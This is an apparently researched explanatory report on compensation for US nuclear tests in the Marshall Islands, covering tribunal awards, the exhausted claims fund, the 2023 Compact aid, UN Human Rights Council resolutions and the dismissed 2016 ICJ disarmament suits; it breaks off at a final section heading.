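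Experts presented more than twenty ways to reach the limit, costing from $218 million to $1.4 billion. The Tribunal narrowed the choice to two. The Bikinians preferred to have the contaminated topsoil removed and replaced, for $504.7 million. The other plan would remove about a third less soil and treat the rest with potassium fertiliser to reduce how much caesium plants absorb. It would cost $360.5 million but require monitoring and repeated treatment for a century. Under both plans, the contaminated soil would go into a sealed causeway between two of the islands. The Tribunal chose the cheaper plan and deducted $109 million that Congress had already provided, leaving $251.5 million. It also refused a request for about $83 million for houses, roads and power, because it considered economic losses of that kind already covered by the award for lost use.

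The US government objected that 15 millirem was only a guideline. Lum and colleagues confirmed this and noted that the binding American rule for closed nuclear facilities was 25 millirem. American agencies had agreed to use the lower figure at two former weapons plants, Hanford and Rocky Flats, but nobody planned to live or farm there. Keeping people out is a much cheaper way to meet a dose limit than cleaning the ground until they can eat what grows in it. The Bush administration preferred a limit of 100 millirem (1 mSv) and argued that people on atolls where clean-up had taken place were already receiving less than 15 millirem. That was a reasonable argument against spending more on those atolls, but it did not apply to Bikini, where the community had not returned.

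The Bikinians had nearly starved on Rongerik, and on Kili rough seas cut off fishing and supplies for months at a time. For this hardship, the Tribunal awarded 4,500 dollars per person for each year on Rongerik in 1946 and 1947, and 3,000 dollars per person for each year on Kili from 1949 to 1982. It awarded nothing for 1948, when the community spent several months in relative comfort on Kwajalein. In the earlier Enewetak case, the Tribunal had called such amounts "somewhat arbitrary". Two passages of the decision give the sum for hardship as 33,814,500 dollars, but the concluding total includes it as 33,815,500. Only the lower figure can come from multiplying these rates by whole numbers of people, so the total award seems to contain an error of 1,000 dollars.

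The dispute over rents affects only the first component, the award for lost use. Without that award, the people of Bikini would still have been entitled to 285 million dollars, nearly twice the entire fund.

### Where the money went

By 2001 the fund had earned about 160 million dollars instead of the expected 270 million. It lost 15 per cent of its value in 1987, the year of a stock market crash, and fell again in 2001 and 2002. Under the agreement, the fund's managers had to cover any shortfall in the scheduled payments from the original 150 million. Paying out 270 million would therefore have left about 40 million. The Tribunal also paid far more for illness than the 45.75 million the negotiators had planned. By 2004 about 4 million remained, and by 2009 the fund was effectively empty.

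| Award | Decided | Amount (million dollars) | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness and injury | From 1991 | Over 91 | Roughly four-fifths |
| Enewetak land | 2000 | 386 | About 0.4 per cent |
| Bikini land | 2001 | 563 | About 0.4 per cent |
| Utrik land | 2006 | 307 | Nothing |
| Rongelap land | 2007 | 1,031 | Nothing |

By the end of 2004, the Tribunal had paid 71 million dollars for illness, or 84 per cent of what it had awarded for illness by then. People whose claims succeeded later found little money left. Land claimants received a much smaller share of their awards, partly because the Tribunal had put sick people first. In 1996 it rejected a request from the people of Enewetak to set aside for land claims half of the 45.75 million dollars it had for awards. This was probably the right choice, given how many claimants were dying. It also made little difference to the landowners,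 because even the whole 45.75 million would have covered only 2 per cent of their eventual awards.

The percentages leave out other money the atolls received from the United States. The four communities also received direct payments from the fund, and Congress had given Bikini money for clean-up and resettlement. The Tribunal subtracted such payments before reaching its totals, so the awards are what it thought was still owed.

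Piggott's plan would have avoided unpaid awards by limiting each claimant's award to what the fund could pay. His successors' approach left people with awards that nobody was obliged to pay, but it produced a detailed estimate of the damage that the Marshall Islands could take to Congress.

### The petition of 2000

The agreement left the Marshall Islands one way to seek more compensation. Under Article IX, headed "Changed Circumstances", it could submit a request to Congress if loss or damage came to light after the agreement took effect, could not reasonably have been identified earlier, and made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". Congress had no duty to provide any money, even if a request met these conditions.

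The Marshall Islands government submitted its petition in September 2000. With the Bikini award added, it was asking for about 3.3 billion dollars:

- 14 million for unpaid awards for illness
- 949 million for the land awards to Bikini and Enewetak
- 50 million for clinics and other medical infrastructure
- 45 million a year for fifty years of health care

The petitioners relied mainly on information that had appeared since the settlement. In the early 1990s the United States declassified the yields of the 66 tests other than Bravo, along with records suggesting that fallout had reached many more atolls than the four named in the agreement. American radiation guidance had also become stricter. According to the petition, the accepted limit fell from 500 millirem a year at the time of the agreement to 100 and then to 15. The petitioners also cited the fund's poor earnings and the unexpectedly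 high cost of medical care.

In November 2004 the US State, Energy and Defense departments recommended against granting the petition. They argued that disappointing investments and high medical costs were not newly discovered injuries. Citing a 1994 nationwide survey whose results the Nitijela had rejected, they said the evidence showed present effects of the fallout only in the northern atolls. They also thought the Tribunal had been too generous because it paid for conditions that American schemes did not recognise and paid people who had probably received little radiation. Congress did not grant the petition.

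Under the wording of Article IX, the American position was strong on the largest sums. Most of the unpaid money was for Bikini and Enewetak, and both governments had known in 1983 that those atolls were badly contaminated. The agreement stated that nobody could yet say when the Bikinians could go home. The declassified records could support new claims from atolls that the negotiators had thought were safe. The stricter clean-up standard was a better argument, because it was new and raised the cost of restoring the land. Lum and colleagues regarded the EPA guideline as a changed circumstance, but doubted that it would necessarily have applied to such a clean-up in the United States.

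### The second attempt in court

The people of Bikini and Enewetak returned to the American courts in 2006. They now had the evidence that judges had found lacking in 1988, because the Tribunal had assessed their losses and the fund had paid less than half of 1 per cent of that amount. They argued that closing the courts to them without providing adequate compensation was itself a taking of property under the US Constitution.

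The Court of Federal Claims, the successor to the court that had heard the original suits, dismissed both cases in 2007. An appeals court upheld the dismissals in January 2009, finding that the agreement had removed the claims from the courts' jurisdiction. In April 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Bikinians' appeal. One solution Lum and colleagues had listed in 2005 was for Congress to let federal judges review the Tribunal's awards and order the United States to pay them. Congress did not do so, and any further payment remained a political decision.

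### Was the settlement fair?

The United States argues first that the two governments agreed to a settlement and that Marshallese voters approved it. A settlement gives the claimant certain money in place of an uncertain lawsuit, and it is worth little to the party that pays if the claimant can reopen it whenever the damage turns out to be greater. Washington also disputes the Tribunal's valuations, which it had no part in making. Finally, it points to its total spending on compensation, health care, monitoring and clean-up, which American officials put at 531 million dollars by 2004 and later at more than 600 million.

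Marshallese officials reply that much of this money paid for American research and did not directly help the exposed communities. The Department of Energy's budget partly supports their claim. Of the $6.3 million the department set aside each year for health and environmental programmes in the islands, only about $1.1 million went to medical services.

The Marshallese object mainly to the conditions under which they signed the settlement. Their negotiators did not know the yields of all the tests, though the United States did. No appraiser had yet valued the land, and no tribunal had examined the illnesses. Thornburgh and colleagues understood that both the Tribunal and the claimants regarded the $150 million as an arbitrary figure produced by politics, and they judged it manifestly inadequate. The Marshall Islands government had commissioned their review, which mainly examined whether the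 Tribunal's procedures were fair, so their opinion on the sum carries less weight than their findings on procedure.

150 million dollars was a low price for settling the lawsuits then before the courts, since individual suits claimed at least three times as much. Some discount was reasonable because the plaintiffs could have lost. By the time the agreement took effect, the court had rejected some of their claims, and no judge had ruled that the United States owed them anything. But the agreement also ended the claims of people who had never sued and people who would fall ill decades later. The United States had promised all of them a "just and adequate" settlement, and 150 million dollars would not have covered even the remaining cost of cleaning up Bikini.

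## What has the Marshall Islands obtained since the tribunal's money ran out?

The Marshall Islands has secured far more American money than the Tribunal had to distribute, but the United States does not regard it as compensation for the tests. In 2023 the two governments agreed on $2.3 billion in aid over twenty years. This appears to include a $700 million trust fund, which Marshallese officials want to use for people harmed by American military activities. The Marshall Islands has obtained few records and little acknowledgement. The United States offered to pay for easier access to documents it had already handed over, and it has not apologised.

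### What each side had to bargain with

Under the Compact of Free Association, the United States defends the islands and can bar any other country's forces from them. It has similar agreements with two neighbours, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau. The three countries have about 200,000 people but cover an area of ocean larger than the continental United States, according to Kimball (2023), in *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Deal on Nuclear Testing Impacts*. Keeping Chinese forces out of that area became more important to Washington as American rivalry with China grew.

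The US military also tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll, firing them unarmed from California, nearly 7,000 kilometres away, and tracking them with radar as they arrive. The range would be hard to replace because it needs a long stretch of almost empty ocean with instruments at the far end. Kimball lists the Kwajalein base among the rights that the new Compact would extend. But a 2003 agreement already allowed the United States to use the range until 2066, so the Marshallese could not threaten to close it in 2023.

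The part of the Compact about to expire was the aid. Between 2004 and 2023 the United States provided $722 million in grants and paid $276 million into a trust fund. That is about $50 million a year for a country of 37,000 people, according to the population figure in Tahiti Infos' *Essais nucléaires américains* (2026). A long delay would therefore have hurt the Marshallese budget before it affected any American base. The Marshallese could still embarrass Washington by refusing to sign, and their neighbours supported them. In July 2023 the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political organisation, wrote to President Biden asking the United States to address the health effects of the tests.

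### The Compact renewal of 2023

Negotiators for the United States and the Marshall Islands signed a memorandum on 12 January 2023, after months of argument over the nuclear tests. The magazine *Arms Control Today* obtained a copy, which included these sums.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| General assistance | $50 million a year from 2024 |
| Joint health care programmes | $200 million over 20 years |
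| Trust fund for priorities chosen by the Marshall Islands | $700 million |
| Better access to documents about the tests | $10 million |
| Museum and research facility on the tests | $5 million |

Joseph Yun, the American negotiator, said the United States would pay for the health, welfare and development of "nuclear-affected communities" and for a new hospital. He also said the Marshallese would control how the money was spent.

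Micronesia and Palau signed their final agreements that May. The Marshall Islands did not sign until 16 October, about two weeks after the old funding expired. *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands* (Rostampour, 2023) reports that the dispute was still over the damage from the tests. Three days after the signing, Yun acknowledged to a congressional committee that adding language about the tests had helped end the deadlock. The trust fund was the same size as in January, so the Marshallese seem to have gained wording rather than money by waiting. Congress approved the package in March 2024, and it took effect on 1 May.

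The draft law did not make clear whether the $2.3 billion included the trust fund. Marshallese officials described the fund as additional, but the January figures suggest it was included. They add up to about $1.9 billion with the fund and $1.2 billion without it, which would leave nearly half of the $2.3 billion unexplained.

The $2.3 billion in new money happens to be roughly what the Tribunal awarded for damage to land, but it does not pay those awards. Most of it continues the ordinary aid of the previous twenty years, at a little over twice the previous level, not adjusted for inflation. Even if the whole trust fund went to landowners, it would cover less than a third of what the Tribunal awarded them.

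The fund may also have to serve other people. Phillip Muller, the chief Marshallese negotiator, wanted it to help citizens "who have suffared because of U.S. nuclear or other military activities". That could include people who lost the use of their islands to the missile range. Under the memorandum, the Marshall Islands chooses the priorities, but both governments must agree on the procedures. Amata Coleman Radewagen, American Samoa's delegate to the US House, complained that much in the agreements was ambiguous and left to the parties' discretion.

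The ambiguity probably helped both governments sign. Jack Ading, the Marshallese foreign minister, could point to "substantial increases" in funding while admitting that he and his colleagues had not managed to resolve the nuclear legacy. Yun could assure Congress that the old settlement, the Section 177 Agreement, "remains in effect".

If Washington called the money nuclear compensation, it would come close to admitting that the settlement was inadequate, as the Marshall Islands has argued to Congress since 2000. The Marshall Islands puts the uncompensated damage at about $3 billion. Calling the money aid implies no debt. The United States took the same approach in 1955, when it paid Japan over the *Lucky Dragon* without admitting liability. Because the money is labelled aid, it goes to the Marshallese government on terms agreed with Washington, and a Bikinian with an unpaid award gains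 no new right to collect that award.

### What Americans receive for fallout from Nevada

In the summer of 2023, members of Congress and American officials told Marshallese leaders that there was "no more money" for nuclear compensation. Days later the Senate voted to expand the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, according to the Pacific Islands News Association's *Marshalls ‘astounded’ at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan* (2023). The Act pays uranium workers, people who took part in atmospheric tests, and "downwinders", who lived where fallout from the Nevada test site landed. The Senate's bill also covered Guam, an American territory more than 2,000 kilometres from Bikini and Enewetak, but not the Marshall Islands.

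That bill did not become law, and the Act lapsed in June 2024 after paying out about $2.6 billion. Congress revived the Act in July 2025 with larger payments but did not include Guam.

| Group | Payment before 2024 | Payment since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Participants in atmospheric tests | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Downwinders originally had to show that they had lived in certain counties of Nevada, Utah or Arizona for two years during the testing and had developed a cancer on the Act's list. Congress has since cut the residence requirement, usually to one year, and extended the eligible areas to include all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico. It also added payments for people who lived near certain sites contaminated by nuclear waste. Claimants do not have to prove their dose or show that radiation caused their illness.

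The Nuclear Claims Tribunal used the same kind of presumption as the American scheme for downwinders, and its awards for illness averaged about $44,000, close to the old downwinder payment. Early claimants were therefore treated similarly under the two schemes, but the gap became large once the Marshallese money ran out. The American fund ran short too, in 2000, and some claimants received letters promising to pay them later. Congress added money the following year, but it has not done the same for the Tribunal. A downwinder who qualifies today can receive $100,000, while someone from Rongelap who develops the same cancer has no fund left to claim from.

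PINA also reports that the Tribunal concluded that even the most exposed American downwinders had received less radiation than the least exposed Marshallese. Later estimates do not support so broad a claim. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated average thyroid doses of more than 100 mGy in a few American counties, compared with the 33 mGy that Simon and colleagues later calculated for adults on Majuro. Adults on the northern atolls of Utrik and Rongelap, however, received doses far above the average for any American county.

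The Act covers Americans who took part in the Pacific tests, so a sailor who was at Bikini for Castle Bravo can claim, while an islander exposed to the same cloud cannot. The US government can reply that the Marshallese have their own settlement. It can also say that the Act deals with harm done inside the United States, but that doesn't explain why it covers Americans exposed in the Pacific. The most likely explanation for the difference is that downwinders and veterans, unlike the Marshallese, elect members of Congress.

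### Appeals to the Human Rights Council

After American judges refused to hear the land claims and the Marshall Islands lost its ICJ suits over nuclear disarmament, the country turned to the UN Human Rights Council. The Council has 47 member states, and its resolutions are not legally binding. On 7 October 2022 it adopted its first resolution on the human rights effects of the testing without a vote (UN Human Rights Council, *Technical assistance and capacity-building to address the human rights implications*, 2022).

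The resolution's title helps explain why no state forced a vote. The sponsors asked for UN help for the Marshall Islands instead of condemning the United States. In the resolution, the UN Human Rights Council recognised that the Marshallese government was not responsible for the tests, but this did not oblige anyone else to pay. In a statement the same day, the United States said it had provided about $850 million to affected communities, including payments made before the Compact.

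The Council also asked OHCHR for a report. OHCHR visited the islands three times, although a UN budget crisis limited its work. In its September 2024 report, it argued that the Section 177 Agreement did not necessarily rule out further redress under international law. It reasoned that the Marshallese had accepted the agreement while under American authority and without all the relevant information.

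The United States can reasonably answer that the Marshall Islands renewed the Compact as an independent state in 2003 and again in 2023, knowing the yields of the tests both times. In 2003 it also had the Tribunal's valuations for Enewetak and Bikini, and by 2023 it had those for Utrik and Rongelap, yet it left the settlement in place each time. The Marshallese can respond that refusing to renew would have cost them much of their budget. They had more information in 2023 than in 1983, but they still depended heavily on American money.

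According to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*, the UN experts recommended that the United States "fully acknowledge its role" and consider apologising formally and funding full reparation. The UN Human Rights Council then adopted a second resolution, which requested another report and a debate that would include the Marshallese National Nuclear Commission, according to the Council's programme (2026).

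OHCHR presented the new report on 1 October 2026 and concluded that there had been no just settlement. According to the Tamil Guardian, OHCHR takes the view that the Compact and the settlement did not cover moral damage, environmental degradation or harm to future generations. That is too broad if applied to the Tribunal, which awarded the Bikinians money for hardship in exile and for restoring their land, although claimants received almost none of it.

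Reuters reports that OHCHR called on the United States to provide health care as a remedy. OHCHR had found in 2024 that the Marshall Islands had no cancer specialist and could not offer chemotherapy or radiotherapy, so patients had to go abroad. Fifty-eight per cent of people with cancer died within five years of diagnosis. Better treatment would help everyone with cancer, without anyone having to decide which cancers the fallout had caused.

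In the debate, UN special rapporteur Bernard Duhaime described the cracked concrete dome over the waste on Runit Island as a nuclear time bomb. That probably exaggerates how much a leak would add to the contamination. Enewetak's lagoon already contains about 100 times as much plutonium as the dome, according to Kimball, and the US Department of Energy says seepage would not significantly change radiation levels there. But this also means that far more plutonium is in the lagoon, which the dome was never meant to clean up, than under the dome.

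The United States took no part in the debate because it had disengaged from the Council in 2025, accusing it of bias against Israel. In 2022, by contrast, it had set out its objections.

On 7 October, exactly four years after the first resolution, the Council adopted another by consensus. PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026) reports that Samoa introduced it for a group of eight Pacific states, including Fiji and Kiribati. Samoa's ambassador, Nella Pepe Tavita-Levy, reminded the Council that the Marshallese had not asked for the trusteeship or for nuclear tests on their islands. The resolution requests more technical help from OHCHR. The Marshall Islands has kept its case before the UN and obtained expert support for it, but no money from the United States.

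### Records that remain secret

The 2024 agreements include $10 million for documents. According to OHCHR, the money is for improving access to information "previously provided" to the Marshall Islands, so it does not require the United States to release anything new. The United States can also attach conditions to the grant. The World Council of Churches' *Human rights and the legacy of nuclear testing* (2025) still called for the full release of heavily redacted documents. In 2026 OHCHR asked for radiation exposure data and testing records.

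Such records show, for example, that American officials knew after Castle Bravo that people on Ailuk Atoll would receive more radiation than the permitted limit unless they left. The officials decided that the possible health risks did not justify the effort of evacuating them. The United States still recognises only Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik as affected atolls.

The exact composition of fallout can reveal how a bomb was built, which can be a good reason to keep some records secret. That reason is much weaker for measurements of the radiation people received. Washington also has a financial reason to be cautious about releasing records, since new evidence of damage could support another request to Congress under the settlement's "changed circumstances" clause.

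### An apology

In 1995 an official American committee on radiation experiments concluded that doctors and researchers had apparently neither sought nor obtained the consent of the Marshallese for tests and treatment, and it recommended an apology. The US government apologised to its own citizens who had been subjects of radiation experiments but not to the Marshallese, according to OHCHR.

Part of the grievance concerns the islanders' return to Rongelap in 1957. The United States declared the atoll perfectly safe, while noting that their return would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". This statement shows that officials saw a scientific benefit in the islanders living on contaminated land, though it does not prove that the United States sent them back in order to study them.

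President Hilda Heine told the Human Rights Council in September 2024 that her people had still received no official apology, PINA reports. In the 2026 debate, the Marshallese senator David Anitok also blamed the UN, saying its trusteeship had failed his people. OHCHR has suggested an apology through the Trusteeship Council, but this would be hard to obtain without support from the countries that carried out the tests. The Council decides by majority, and its only remaining members are the five permanent members of the Security Council. Three of those five, the United States, Britain and France, tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific.

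## Why did the Marshall Islands lose its disarmament suits of 2014–2016?

The Marshall Islands lost because the International Court of Justice found that the country had no legal dispute with the states it was suing. It had publicly accused all nuclear-armed states of breaking a duty to negotiate disarmament, but it had never put that accusation to Britain, India or Pakistan individually before going to court. Half the judges in the British case did not think this was a reason to dismiss the case. A diplomatic note beforehand would probably have been enough to establish a dispute, though the Marshall Islands could easily still have lost on another ground.

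### What the Marshall Islands asked for

On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed nine applications at the ICJ, one against each state that it believed had nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Tony deBrum, the foreign minister, who had seen the flash of Castle Bravo as a boy, led the effort. The Marshall Islands asked the Court to declare that these states were failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament, and did not seek compensation. In the British case it also asked the Court to order Britain to comply within a year, if necessary by starting the negotiations itself.

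A compensation claim would have had no chance at the ICJ. The United States no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and it regarded the Section 177 Agreement as a full settlement. The Marshall Islands had also accepted that jurisdiction only for events after 17 September 1991, the day it joined the UN, which excluded every test in its islands.

The duty to negotiate comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which nearly every state has joined. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons for the time being, while the other members promise not to acquire any. In return, under Article VI, every member "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the ICJ declared unanimously that states must both pursue these negotiations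 and "bring to a conclusion" the ones they begin.

The Marshall Islands said that Britain had broken this duty by opposing other countries' attempts to start talks, and by improving its nuclear weapons and planning to keep them indefinitely. India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so against them it had to rely on unwritten customary law, which was a harder argument. According to *The Nuclear Disarmament Cases* (Ramkumar and Singh, 2017), Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Court's president in 1996, had written that the duty to negotiate had become customary. But the Court as a whole had not decided the point.

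### Why only three states came before the Court

Britain, India and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states that had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance under the optional clause. France had withdrawn its acceptance in 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it. The Marshall Islands invited the other six nuclear-armed states to consent to its cases against them. States occasionally accept such an invitation, as France did in 2006 when Djibouti sued it, but none of the six did, and the Court never entered their cases on its list.

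The states with by far the most weapons therefore stayed out of court. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, written by the Indian judge, cites a figure from a Marshallese chart that Britain, India and Pakistan together held less than 3 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons.

The Marshall Islands had to accept the optional clause before it could sue under it. It deposited its acceptance on 24 April 2013 and sued exactly one year later. The timing was probably deliberate, because Britain and India both excluded suits by any state that had accepted the clause less than twelve months earlier. They also excluded disputes with other Commonwealth members, so Kiribati, a member where Britain had tested its hydrogen bombs, could not have used the clause against Britain.

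### The votes of 5 October 2016

The Court dismissed all three cases on the same day. It voted 9–7 against the Marshall Islands in the Indian and Pakistani cases. The judges split 8–8 in the British case, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, used his casting vote to dismiss it.

The difference between the British case and the other two came from the Court's vice-president. Yusuf (2016), in *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, found the beginnings of a dispute with Britain but none with India or Pakistan. Ramkumar and Singh explain that he thought those two states had consistently supported disarmament at the UN. Bhandari took a similar view of his own country, and The Wire, an Indian news site, quotes his opinion that India and the Marshall Islands had been "chasing the same goal". But a state can vote for disarmament resolutions while building more weapons, which was the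 Marshallese complaint.

All six judges from nuclear-armed states voted to dismiss the British case. The other two of the sixteen judges who voted for dismissal came from Japan and Italy, which rely on American nuclear protection. This pattern helps explain why critics saw the outcome as political. Alvarez-Jimenez, a law lecturer in New Zealand, wrote in the commentary *The International Law Gaze* that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States" and compared the result with its 1974 judgments, which also avoided ruling on legality. The votes do not prove national bias, however, because ICJ judges do not represent their governments, and the Australian judge, James Crawford, voted against dismissal although his country also relies on American nuclear protection.

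### What counts as a dispute

The ICJ exists to settle disputes, so it can hear a case between two states only if they have one. Since 1924, international judges have defined a dispute broadly, as a disagreement about the facts or the law, or a conflict of legal positions or interests. But one state must positively oppose the other's claim.

In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the International Court of Justice's judgment in the British case, the majority confirmed that a state suing under the optional clause normally does not have to negotiate, protest formally or give notice first. But it held that a dispute exists only if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant opposed its views. In principle, the dispute must exist by the day the applicant files its case.

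The Marshall Islands offered several kinds of evidence, and the majority rejected each of them.

| Evidence | Why the majority rejected it |
|---|---|
| A speech at the UN in September 2013 urging nuclear-armed states to "intensify efforts" on disarmament | It encouraged them to do more and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law |
| A statement at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014 | It criticised nuclear-armed states in general, and Britain was not there |
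| The lawsuit itself and Britain's answers in court | A respondent should have a chance to react before the case begins |
| UN votes, including one of December 2013 on starting negotiations (137 for, 28 against, 20 abstentions), in which the two states took opposite sides | A resolution contains many propositions, and a vote does not show what a state thinks of each |
| Britain's refusal to open negotiations and its renewal of its weapons | The Marshall Islands had never complained about Britain's conduct in particular |

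### The statement at Nayarit

The Marshall Islands came closest to a formal accusation at Nayarit, two months before it sued. Its delegate said that "States possessing nuclear arsenals are failing to fulfil their legal obligations", and named Article VI as the source of those obligations. The Marshall Islands itself counted only nine such states, so it was clear which ones the delegate meant.

The majority answered that Britain had not attended, that the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons rather than disarmament talks, and that the statement did not say what Britain had done wrong. Britain's absence cannot have been decisive, because the Court also dismissed the case against India, which did attend, according to vLex's law report *Marshall Islands v India*. Anyone could also read the statement online. The conference's subject seems an equally weak reason, since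 a state can reasonably complain about the lack of disarmament at a meeting on the weapons' effects.

The majority's better reason was that the statement was so general. It was a sentence about all nuclear-armed states in a conference speech. Governments do not usually reply to such sentences, so Britain's silence was weak evidence of its views. British policy had also been the same for years without any objection from the Marshall Islands, and nobody had raised the matter with senior British officials who visited the islands before the suit.

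Those views were already public, though, and Yusuf lists some of the evidence. Britain had voted every year since 1996 against UN resolutions calling for negotiations to begin, and had often explained why. In 2011 the prime minister, David Cameron, rejected immediate negotiations on a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. In July 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain had voted against a UN working group on disarmament and would not attend its meetings. British ministers had also told Parliament that renewing the country's nuclear weapons was consistent with the NPT. So by February 2014 the two governments had taken opposite positions on what Article VI required, and only evidence that Britain knew the Marshall Islands was accusing it was missing.

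### The argument over awareness

Yusuf thought that the majority had invented the requirement that a respondent be aware of the applicant's claim. The majority cited two earlier judgments, one between Georgia and Russia and the other between Nicaragua and Colombia. In both, he wrote, the judges had merely noted that the respondent knew of the applicant's position, without saying that a dispute required this knowledge. He also found it contradictory to say that an applicant need not give notice but that the respondent must be aware of its claim, since notice is the obvious way to make someone aware. He questioned whether states have mental processes at all, and doubted that judges should examine them.

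Other judges defended the test. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the opinions, Judge Owada of Japan thought awareness was common to all the earlier cases and marked the point at which a difference of opinion becomes a legal dispute. Judge Xue of China wanted to discourage "surprise" litigation, because a state that learns of a complaint in advance may be willing to settle it. Abraham had expressed reservations when the Court developed this approach in earlier cases, but felt obliged to follow it.

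Judge Tomka of Slovakia, who disagreed, noted that in almost a century of international courts in The Hague, no earlier case had failed because there was no dispute when the applicant filed it. In earlier cases, judges had often overlooked a defect that the applicant could fix by filing again. In 2008, for example, the ICJ let Croatia continue a suit against Serbia although one condition had not been met when Croatia filed, because making it file again would have served no purpose.

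Xue's reasonable concern about surprise does not justify dismissing this case. Britain had almost fourteen months to prepare its objections after the Marshall Islands sued, and it could have offered to negotiate at any time. The judges could have dealt with the surprise by giving the two governments more time to talk, without ending the case.

### Bhandari's separate opinion

Bhandari voted for dismissal but criticised the majority's reason. He argued that if the only problem was that Britain did not know about the claim, the Marshall Islands could "easily" fix it by sending proper notice and suing again. Both sides would then have to repeat the full written arguments they had already filed, which would waste everyone's time. Yusuf, who voted against dismissal, made the same criticism.

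Bhandari would have preferred the Court to say that the documents simply showed no dispute, and then to rule on Britain's other objections as well. His first suggestion is hard to reconcile with the hearings, in which the Marshall Islands accused Britain of breaking the law and Britain denied it. His second was more practical, because Britain had raised five objections, and the Marshall Islands would have learned from a ruling on all of them whether a new case had any chance of succeeding.

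The Court left several of Britain's objections undecided. One was that Britain's alleged failure to negotiate would have begun in 1970, when the NPT came into force, but the Marshall Islands had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for events after 17 September 1991. Britain also objected that the Marshall Islands had accepted jurisdiction only for the purpose of this dispute, which Britain's own declaration accepting jurisdiction did not allow, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. The most serious objection was that the other nuclear powers were absent from the case.

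### The Monetary Gold principle

The ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. Lawyers call this the Monetary Gold principle, after a case about gold that German forces took from Rome in 1943. The gold had belonged to Albania's central bank, and Italy asked the Court for it as compensation for a wrong it said Albania had committed. In 1954 the Court refused to rule on the claim, because it would first have had to decide whether Albania had broken the law, and Albania had not consented to its jurisdiction.

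Britain argued that the same principle protected it. Disarmament negotiations need several participants, it said, so the court could not find that Britain had failed to negotiate without also judging the United States, Russia and the other nuclear states. Bhandari thought this objection substantial because the states holding more than 97 per cent of nuclear weapons were absent from the case.

But the ICJ can still judge a state when others may have done the same thing. In an earlier Pacific case, Nauru sued Australia alone over land ruined by phosphate mining, although Australia, New Zealand and Britain had jointly held Nauru as a trust territory before its independence. In 1992 the ICJ allowed the case to continue because it could decide whether Australia had broken its obligations without first deciding whether the other two had. Australia settled the following year.

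How the principle would have applied to Britain depends on the claim. Britain made its own decisions to vote against a working group and stay away from its meetings, so judges could have asked whether it acted in good faith without ruling on any other state's conduct. The principle was much more likely to bar the claim that Britain had failed to bring negotiations to a conclusion, because no state can conclude a disarmament treaty by itself and judges would have had to determine who was responsible for the failure. Crawford therefore wanted the Court to hear full argument on what Article VI requires before ruling on the objection.

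Tomka believed that there was a dispute, and he did not think the Monetary Gold principle strictly applied. But a nuclear-armed state's willingness to disarm depends on what its rivals are prepared to do, and he did not see how the Court could assess Britain's behaviour fairly without hearing from those rivals. He therefore voted that a dispute existed but that the case should stop, which is why the judges divided 8–8 on the first question and 9–7 in Britain's favour on the second.

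### The suit in the American courts

The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in a federal court in California on the day it went to the ICJ. It made essentially the same complaint under Article VI and asked the judge to order the US government to begin negotiations. The case did not require US consent to international jurisdiction, but it raised the question of whether an American judge could tell the president how to conduct foreign policy.

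The court dismissed the suit in February 2015. It held that an order against the United States could not cure the harm the Marshall Islands alleged, because the judge had no power to make other countries negotiate. It also considered the matter to be a question for the political branches of government.

An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 July 2017. It ruled that Article VI is not "self-executing", meaning that American judges cannot enforce it unless Congress passes a law allowing them to. It also agreed that the courts were not equipped to decide when, with whom and on what terms the United States should negotiate over its weapons. The California suit thus failed partly because disarmament depends on states that were not in court, a problem that had also troubled Tomka in The Hague.

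### How Britain and the Court responded

Bedjaoui, whom the Marshall Islands had chosen to sit in the case because the Court had no Marshallese judge, warned that the judgment might encourage respondents to withdraw from the Court's jurisdiction. Britain stayed within it but changed its declaration under the optional clause on 22 February 2017, less than five months after the judgment. A state must now give Britain at least six months' written notice of a claim and of its intention to sue. Britain also excluded any dispute connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons unless the United States, Russia, France and China have all consented to the Court's jurisdiction and are parties to the case.

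With the second of these changes, Britain gave itself the protection it had asked the judges for under the Monetary Gold principle. The four other governments are very unlikely to consent, so no state can realistically use the optional clause to bring the Marshallese case against Britain again. In March 2017 Pakistan also filed a new declaration, which excluded matters of national security.

The ICJ has kept the awareness test but made it easier to satisfy. In November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar argued that there was no dispute because the two governments had not exchanged clearly opposed legal positions. In July 2022 the Court rejected this argument, reasoning that a respondent could otherwise prevent a case by staying silent. It relied on reports by UN investigators, speeches by both governments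 at the UN, and a diplomatic note setting out The Gambia's complaint. Myanmar had not answered the note in the month before The Gambia sued.

The 2022 judgment in The Gambia's case also helps states that sue over a wrong done to others. In 2016 Xue observed that the Marshall Islands was acting largely for the international community, and that the Court had not settled when a state may do so. In 2022 the majority held, over Xue's dissent, that any party to the Genocide Convention can sue another for breaking it, even if it has suffered no special injury. The Court has not decided whether parties to the NPT have the same right under Article VI.

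### Would a diplomatic note have been enough?

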